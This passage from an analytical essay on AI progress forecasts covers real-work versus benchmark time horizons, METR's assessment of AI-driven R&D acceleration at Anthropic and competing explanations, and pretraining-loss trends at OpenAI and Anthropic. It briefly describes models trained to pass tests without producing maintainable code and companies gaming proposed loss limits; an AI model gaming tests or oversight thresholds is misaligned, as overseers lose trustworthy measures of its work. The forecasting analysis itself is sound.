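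So the conversion probably inflates the essay's most dramatic numbers, but the basic finding does not depend on ECI scores. A fifth of METR's 27 hours is 5.4 hours, which is 20 times the adjusted figure for OpenAI and 36 times the adjusted figure for Google.

### Three objections

Naam discusses three objections in an addendum. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. The direct comparison with METR's result largely resolves this objection, although the index makes the gap look more precise than it is.

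Anthropic may also be far ahead, in which case records from OpenAI and Google are weak evidence about the best models. Such a lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which divide the best model's horizon by that of companies that may not have had that model. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own scores. It is still unknown whether Anthropic's models also do much worse on real tasks than on benchmarks, and Naam criticises the company for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

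The most serious objection is that some logged tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers remove broken tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, it has to complete all the others, and the 80% horizon falls to zero however good the model is.

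On the previous section's illustrative curve, which has a slope of 0.7, the 80% horizon would look 2.7 times too short if 10% of the tasks were impossible. If about 18% were impossible, it would look 33 times too short, enough to account for Naam's whole gap at OpenAI. Nobody has published the real share of impossible tasks. An auditor could estimate it by giving a sample of failed tasks to experienced employees with the same access and instructions as the agent.

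Some of the gap may also come from whose working time each organisation uses to measure difficulty, rather than from worse performance by the models. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its earlier comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a task that counts as 16 minutes there might count as one and a half to five hours at METR, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

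Ratios of minutes can also exaggerate differences in ability. Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for models as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and the internal 80% horizons all fall within that range. If researchers' tasks follow the same pattern, a small rise in reliability could raise a model's 80% horizon from 9 minutes to 30 and close most of a threefold gap.

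### A lower level or slower growth

If the time horizon on real work is always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both double at the same pace, and the real-work horizon reaches any threshold about five doublings later (log2 33 is about 5.0). That delays the date by 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by 35 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. If the ratio between the two horizons is growing, however, the benchmark's doubling time is too short for real work, and the error grows with every year of the forecast.

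Naam argues that the gap is widening, and Faisal estimates that it has roughly tripled since June. Part of that increase must come from the forecasts he uses for comparison. For the gap to triple between June and October while the internal horizon also rises, the projected horizon has to double at least once every two and a half months. METR's measured horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace they would slightly more than double over those four months, so the gap could have tripled only if the internal horizon had shrunk.

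OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the growth rate. The first two rows below repeat the curve-drawing exercise for March and October. The other two show the results if we assume that one task in five is impossible and measure success only on the rest.

| Assumption | Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks possible | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
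| All tasks possible | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| One in five impossible | 50% | 72 minutes | 4.1 hours | 4 months |
| One in five impossible | 80% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

At 50% success, AI performance seems to be improving only a little more slowly on real work than on METR's benchmark. At 80%, progress nearly stops if every task was possible, but is fairly fast if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. Naam's case for slow growth relies on the 80% figures, which depend most on this assumption. Each column comes from only two success rates, so the table can't settle whether growth is slow, but it does show that knowing the share of impossible tasks would.

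Starting from a 16-minute horizon in October 2026, models would reach a working month on real tasks at 80% success in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in early 2041 if it doubled every 19 months. If one task in five is impossible, the slower growth rate from the table moves the date to autumn 2030. The illustrative benchmark forecast at the same success rate was mid-2028. A lower starting horizon alone therefore delays the forecast by about a year here, while slower growth could delay it by more than a decade.

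Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the growth rate in either direction. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the gain may come from people learning which jobs agents handle well. But OpenAI also observed in September that researchers were delegating higher-level work. If October's four-hour tasks were harder than March's, the success rates understate how much the models improved. OpenAI could separate the two effects by having each new model attempt the same sample of tasks from March.

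ErnestScribbler found that the benchmark's doubling time hardly depends on how METR times people, but that is no evidence that AI improves at the same speed on work outside the benchmark.

### Work that tests cannot score

Passing a test is also a lower standard than most employers use. Software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, told METR they would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. In related work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

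If maintainers rejected a quarter of the passing changes at every task length, an agent would have to pass the tests on two-thirds of tasks to produce acceptable work half the time. On the illustrative curve, that would reduce a 27-hour horizon to 10 hours. There would be no 80% horizon, because at most 75% of the work would be acceptable even on the easiest tasks. The doubling time would not change if the rejected share stayed constant. If developers trained models to pass tests without making their code easier to maintain, the rejected share would rise, and the horizon for acceptable work would grow more slowly than the benchmark horizon.

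Some work has no test to pass. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues gave models several tasks that depend on judgement. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. METR rated every model from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

Press accounts sound bleaker. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that none was good enough to use. These accounts are compatible with METR's own labels if a design can barely meet METR's standard without being worth running. The labels are more informative for a forecaster because they record a change over the year, while the count of useful designs stayed at zero.

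Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in September, evaluating Opus 5.5 partly on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments that people had rated. Models' grades on such a task can be compared with people's, but there is no correct answer that a program could work out. Developers therefore can't easily use it for the kind of reinforcement learning that improved models' mathematics and code so quickly.

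These results don't yet provide a growth rate, because METR has only a few such tasks and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't measure how much the models improved. According to Faisal, METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to research judgement is assuming that it improves as fast as programming, though assuming no improvement would be hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's results.

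People inside OpenAI describe a similar mixture. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that humans had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the models in coming up with ideas.

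Judgement matters most for forecasts of automated AI research, because someone has to choose which experiments to spend computing power on. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR considered it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR (2026) had found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the new model could fully automate AI research and development.

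## The speed-up measured at Anthropic and its rival explanations

An AI that cannot take over AI research may still speed it up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the difference. If so, forecasts that extend the older trend give dates that are too late. Even the newer trend may be too slow, because better models could speed up research further. But other causes could have produced the same scores, and some of them would eventually stop raising scores.

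### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more internal data than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

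Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

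The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses both public benchmarks and Anthropic's own, and the company can score models it never released. METR could put those models on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

On this index, Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of forum posts that includes redrawn versions of METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier pace at about 15 points a year.

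The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Assuming larger gaps in difficulty between the hardest tasks, for example, makes recent models appear to have advanced further. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation.

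The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Considering all the evidence, including the redacted material, most of the METR team estimated a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

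Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards the same figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 1.5 in one of the company's model reports six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in another. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

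### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, this means that without AI it would be improving them 1.2 times as fast as before.

Part of the argument is that faster growth in training compute can be ruled out as the cause. Compute was already growing throughout the earlier period, so it could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster. METR, which has seen the figures, is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also supports this from outside the company, reporting that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, though the largest models may be exceptions.

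The same test applies to hiring, since a research staff that grows at a constant rate is also part of the old trend. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. dprkay notes that a third preferred an explanation that is redacted in the public version and described only as a non-AI factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

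The public evidence does not justify the step from there to 80%. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important number for forecasting, and METR calls that number substantially uncertain.

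They can at least check whether the number is plausible. Cotra works out how much AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves to double overall progress.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for two to three times.
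2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the uplift now needed is about tenfold.

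Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold uplift very unlikely for an earlier model, if that meant AI was worth as much as every employee doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone provide a speed-up of more than twofold. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree.

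Even if *training* compute is ruled out, the computation researchers use for experiments could still explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it only 1.46-fold. AI's direct share of the speed-up is then 46% rather than 80%. Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from incentives, and would need Anthropic's figures to show that it happened.

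### Reasoning training that paid off late

In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a cause for the speed-up that does not involve AI doing research. The industry's best scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. That change came from OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. The scores of Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but do show one in late 2025, which is visible even in the public index. It looks much like OpenAI's, in that the slope suddenly doubles and the line is roughly straight before and after.

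OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, about a year apart. The industry as a whole is not now moving at about four times its original speed, as it should be if AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning training. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should not be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

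The 1.4 estimate fits this reading well. Including other developers adds OpenAI's faster progress of 2024 and 2025 to the earlier period, so Anthropic's recent pace looks less exceptional. METR's exclusion of compute is also consistent with this reading, because a company can move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing its total any faster.

Anthropic's record before the break weakens the explanation that reasoning training caused the speed-up. The company released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's dividing line, so it would have to have waited a long time before using the method at scale. Its earlier pace of 15 AECI points a year also appears to have been fast for models without reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the AECI and 18 on Epoch AI's index. If that ratio holds elsewhere, Anthropic's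 earlier pace equals about 12 or 13 points a year on Epoch AI's index, close to the 14 that Epoch AI finds for reasoning models and about double its figure for others. That earlier pace therefore probably already included some of the gain from reasoning.

METR and nostalgebraist also disagree less than it seems. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it gives its 80% only for October 2026. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration, with AI assistance then keeping it going. The straight line on the chart would then be the sum of a shrinking contribution from reasoning training and a growing one from AI assistance.

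OpenAI's researchers also use strong coding agents heavily. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that their token use has grown about 900% since July and that the code written per contributor, read naively, suggests an eightfold gain in productivity. Yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This would be expected if computation for experiments, not labour, were the limit, but it is not conclusive, because AI could also help researchers choose and analyse the same number of experiments better.

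### A larger class of model

Anthropic's largest models were in its Opus class until 2026, when it added a larger class, Mythos. A larger model can score higher even if the pace of research hasn't changed.

A jump of this kind can look like a steeper slope. Suppose the true pace stayed at 15 points a year, models arrived at regular intervals, and a larger class of model added a fixed number of points halfway through the year. A jump of 9 points would be enough to make a straight line fitted to that year's scores rise by 29 points. If the line also has to start where the old trend ended, the jump would have to be about 12 points.

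Mowshowitz accepts that one can make a case from public models alone for a jump at Mythos and no other change. The scores of Anthropic's internal models count against this, because they keep rising at the faster rate after the jump. dprkay's versions of the chart combine a jump at Mythos with a steeper slope afterwards, 1.63 to 1.69 times the earlier one, or 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has reached twice the old pace only recently, but adds that the whole pattern might be noise.

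Opus models have been improving even faster than Mythos models, at about 35 points a year on one of dprkay's lines. Measuring progress within one class should give a cleaner comparison, but Anthropic can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), so the Opus models may just be catching up.

### Why the cause matters for a date

The explanations differ in whether the gain can lead to further gains. AI systems that are better at research can help build their successors, whereas better reinforcement learning does not in itself give Anthropic another new training method.

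Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks that loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. He raised his estimate of the first stage most, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour. A lack of compute could stop the loop at the second stage, since extra researchers, human or artificial, are of little use if they cannot run experiments. Progress has already doubled without compute growing faster. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the objection, but not a bottleneck somewhat later. His inference depends on labour being the only input that sped up. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the past year is much weaker evidence of what labour could do on its own.

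The research organisation Forethought also counts the months it takes to train each new generation of models as an obstacle, though more efficient algorithms could shorten both training runs and experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

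The table below shows what each explanation implies if the pace is now 29 points a year, and how long it would take to reach a milestone an arbitrary 60 AECI points away. The fourth row assumes that the gain from reasoning training fades after a year, cutting the pace by about a third, as in the earlier invented example about the limits of reinforcement learning. The last two rows assume that compounding doubles the pace with every 58 or every 29 points gained.

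| Explanation | Points gained in the next year | Time to gain 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| A jump from a larger class, with the old pace since | 15 | 48 months |
| A jump, with a faster pace since | 27 to 29 | 25 to 27 months |
| Late reasoning gain that lasts | 29 | 25 months |
| Late reasoning gain that fades after a year | 29 | 32 months |
| AI research that compounds slowly | 36 | 18 months |
| AI research that compounds quickly | 49 | 13 months |

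In the last row, the first 29 points take almost nine months, the next 29 a little over four, and the next 29 about two. The same measured speed-up therefore leads to dates from late 2027 to late 2030, and most of that range comes from different assumptions about what caused the speed-up.

Even if the speed-up came from a one-time gain, it may not end soon. OpenAI's 2024 doubling appears to have raised its pace for well over a year, so a forecaster who accepts nostalgebraist's account should not expect Anthropic to fall back to 15 points a year immediately. If AI caused the speed-up, the gains still might not compound. By Cotra's reasoning, the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the present pace, and if it stopped growing, progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. Davidson still expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI fully automates the research,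 even if the feedback loop is too weak to make progress accelerate after that.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Another year of AECI scores may not be enough to distinguish between the explanations. Three of the six rows have nearly the same predicted gain, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to 23 to 43 points a year, a range that includes the gain predicted for slow compounding. Only a return to the old pace or very fast compounding would produce a clearly different gain.

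Anthropic already has better evidence. Its records show how much compute it devoted to reinforcement learning each month. A steep rise in late 2025 followed by a plateau would support nostalgebraist's explanation. The records also show how much compute its researchers had for experiments, which would test Tadepalli's argument. METR saw metrics on reinforcement learning and the compute used in each part of training, so its 80% may already take some of this into account, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

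Scores from several models of the same size, trained without distillation from a larger one, would show how much of the gain came from Mythos being bigger. If Anthropic published enough internal scores, analysts could also fit separate lines to Opus and Mythos, as Epoch AI did for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Separate lines would allow for both a jump in scores and a change in how fast they rise.

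Progress at other companies provides a test that does not require Anthropic's cooperation. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should have a second acceleration now that its agents are good enough to help, whereas nostalgebraist's account gives no reason to expect one. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, although new methods or more compute could also explain that.

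The most direct test would be for Anthropic to randomly assign some teams a year-old model for a few months, then compare their gains in training efficiency with those of the other teams. The company would lose some progress, and because teams share code and ideas, the measured difference would be too small. But the experiment would measure AI's contribution to research output, which neither a Slack poll nor a count of merged code can do.

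## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

If AI assistance is speeding up research at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic, the effect should show up in OpenAI's pretraining. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the data needed to check: the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 base models (models before any post-training), going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored them all on one fixed sample of its own source code, which it had kept out of their training. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists approximate values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

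| Model | Loss | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that month and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit.

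The ratio is less certain than the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes in it change the ratio a lot. GPT-4.5 had already reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached. The lowest loss to date fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to the 0.76 model, a little under four times as fast.

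### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits for pretraining loss, which no company would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He chose loss because he thinks it tracks the source of a model's intelligence, so his argument also matters to forecasters.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. An ideal compressor uses −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a lower loss means a shorter file. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is equivalent to 1.31 bits per token, and the newer model's loss of 0.76 is equivalent to 1.10 bits, so the newer model could compress the same source code into about 16% less space. Pachocki thinks that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining because knowing what a program does helps to predict its next line.

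He also says that loss has remained a consistent measure for years while models saturated one benchmark after another, and that falls in loss have reliably come with new abilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He expects more abilities that change the field to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but he does not know which ones, and says perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

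He matched abilities to loss values after the fact, which makes the match less useful for forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Almost any quantity that improved between 2022 and 2026 would line up with the same milestones. Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't show how well a model will do on particular tasks. He also concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that small falls near its minimum could bring large gains in ability.

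Loss can even rank two models the wrong way round. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, explain that it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. For yes-or-no questions that a model always answers with the same confidence, the formula is:

loss = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Here a is the share of correct answers and c is the confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right more often, 85% of the time, but 99% confident has a higher loss, 0.70, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6.

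Averaging over many tokens can hide a fatal error too. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a common type of language model can copy one long string of bits confidently, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same loss. In their tests, a string of zeros ending in a single 1 caused this failure. Likewise, one wrong token among thousands can make a program fail while barely changing the average loss. These results show why equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains on long tasks. OpenAI's series still carries some information, since a fall of 0.15 across successive models is unlikely to come from better-judged confidence alone.

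Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This law extrapolated better than the older approach of predicting loss first. But it holds for a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, and developers have changed that ratio greatly to make their models cheaper to run.

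### Kaplan's reply and Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for timelines is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) while hardly changing loss, as comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows.

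Companies could also game a limit on loss. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in text, yet it could be as capable as any other model. A company could look for subtler ways to keep its official loss high, which would also make its published series less useful to forecasters.

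OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss values are not comparable because the companies measured them on different text, but the shapes of the two curves are still informative. In an update that Techkoll describes, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The speedup may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

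### What could have caused the break

Faster research may be one cause of the break in OpenAI's loss trend. OpenAI's staff say its coding agent helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But Anthropic's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so if AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's break, we would expect Anthropic's loss to bend just as sharply. It bends less, which suggests that much of the break comes from OpenAI's particular history.

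gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers such a history. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In the meantime, the company had acquired far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used. Once it had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and scale up several times in quick succession. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the timing fits. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

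A rough calculation shows that such a backlog could be large enough to explain the fall in loss. Suppose available compute grew fourfold a year for two years, or 16-fold in total, and each tenfold increase removes 30% of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.5, 16 times more compute lowers the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.77, almost the whole fall to 0.76, without better algorithms. If the floor is 0.65, the same increase only lowers it to 0.82, and reaching 0.76 would take about 260 times more effective compute. The 30% is an assumption and nobody knows the floor, so the calculation can't confirm gw's account.

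The long flat stretch is also only weak evidence that pretraining research had stalled. GPT-4o was several times smaller than GPT-4 and had about the same loss, so OpenAI had used its improvements to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction. If a company then decides to spend more on each model, loss falls quickly even if its researchers are no more productive. Outsiders could separate the effects of research and spending only if OpenAI published each model's training compute and size along with its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes more modestly from the series that pretraining can still produce gains, and each of these accounts supports that conclusion.

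The break might also be a measurement artefact, because OpenAI may not have corrected its figures for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that came with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4's 0.91 would then be 0.96 on the new scale, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement. Correcting for the change would make the years before 2026 look less flat and the break look smaller, but it would not remove the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

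Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz considers an artefact possible but doubts it. Every model predicts the same text, so if a small sample is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, and much of the error cancels when we compare models. A bias that grows over time would be harder to dismiss. Ord has also pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code, so their loss may have fallen faster on code than on other text.

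Ivanov's data allow a partial check of Ord's concern about code. He measured the perplexity of 19 models with publicly available weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using three datasets for each. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which he used. This makes Ord's concern less likely to explain the whole break, but OpenAI may have shifted its training further towards code than the developers of those models did. OpenAI could largely settle the question by scoring its 13 models on ordinary prose written after they were trained.

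### Why the capability indices show no break in 2026

The trends in OpenAI's pretraining loss and the ECI have changed at different times. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's combined measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), showed a corresponding change in trend. METR's researchers had some reason to expect one, because loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

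Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length or correct their mistakes. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so a model that gets better at using tokens can score higher with almost the same loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens until 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, with similar total progress each year. METR reviews such notes less than its reports, and this one does not necessarily represent the organisation's view.

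The explanation fits the earlier years better than it fits 2026. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.022 a year would raise scores by about 8 points a year, close to the pace of the ECI before reasoning models. A fall of 0.156 a year would raise them by about 56 points a year, but the ECI has recently risen by about 15. Even if OpenAI's models had stopped getting better at using tokens, the fall in loss should have pushed their scores far above the trend.

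So a given fall in loss must have raised scores much less in 2026 than it seems to have done between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That comparison is a weak basis for estimating how much a fall in loss raises scores, because GPT-4.5 came out nine months later and probably had better post-training too. Better prediction may also help less when a model can already reason its way to the answer. Or the newest models may have improved in ways that the indices don't measure, because many of the benchmarks in them are close to saturation. For example, solving famous open problems in mathematics doesn't raise a model's score on an index if the model could already answer nearly all of the index's mathematics questions.

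The time between the break in index progress and the break in loss also differs between companies. Anthropic's faster progress on the index, which nostalgebraist dates to late 2025, began shortly before the apparent bend in its loss. At OpenAI, progress on the index sped up more than a year before the decline in loss did. The data cover only two companies, with one break of each kind at each, so they can't establish that a fall in loss predicts a later rise in scores.

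### Progress without better pretraining

Ivanov asked how fast models improve if loss does not. He took the open-weight reasoning models that had an ECI score and a publicly available base model, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his hardware. The remaining 19 came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on text from after the models' training, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear equation:

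ECI = constant + b × (log-perplexity) + g × (release date)

The coefficient g is the number of points that models gain per year if loss stays the same. Ivanov's estimate is 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. Simple changes to the method hardly affected the result. More drastic ones, such as using only one developer's models, could move the estimate further, but 52% stayed within their margins of error.

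If the result also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is far from sure that it does. The release date in his equation captures everything other than loss that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but also training aimed at benchmarks. Developers of open-weight models can also train on the output of stronger closed models. Some of their gains at fixed loss may therefore depend on better pretraining at another company, in which case those gains would end if every company stopped improving its base models.

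The estimate could also be too low because companies that could not lower their loss would move researchers and computing power to post-training. In addition, all 19 models already use reasoning, so the equation leaves out the jump that came with its introduction. OpenAI's models gained 18 ECI points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, nearly three times Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year. If another new method brought a similar jump, progress would be faster than a forecast based on that rate.

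The estimate shows roughly how much a timeline depends on pretraining. Open-weight models would gain 60 points in four and a half years at 13.3 points a year, but would need almost nine years at 6.9 points a year. A forecaster who expects pretraining to stall should therefore predict a considerably later date, but has no reason to expect progress to stop.

### From a falling loss to a date

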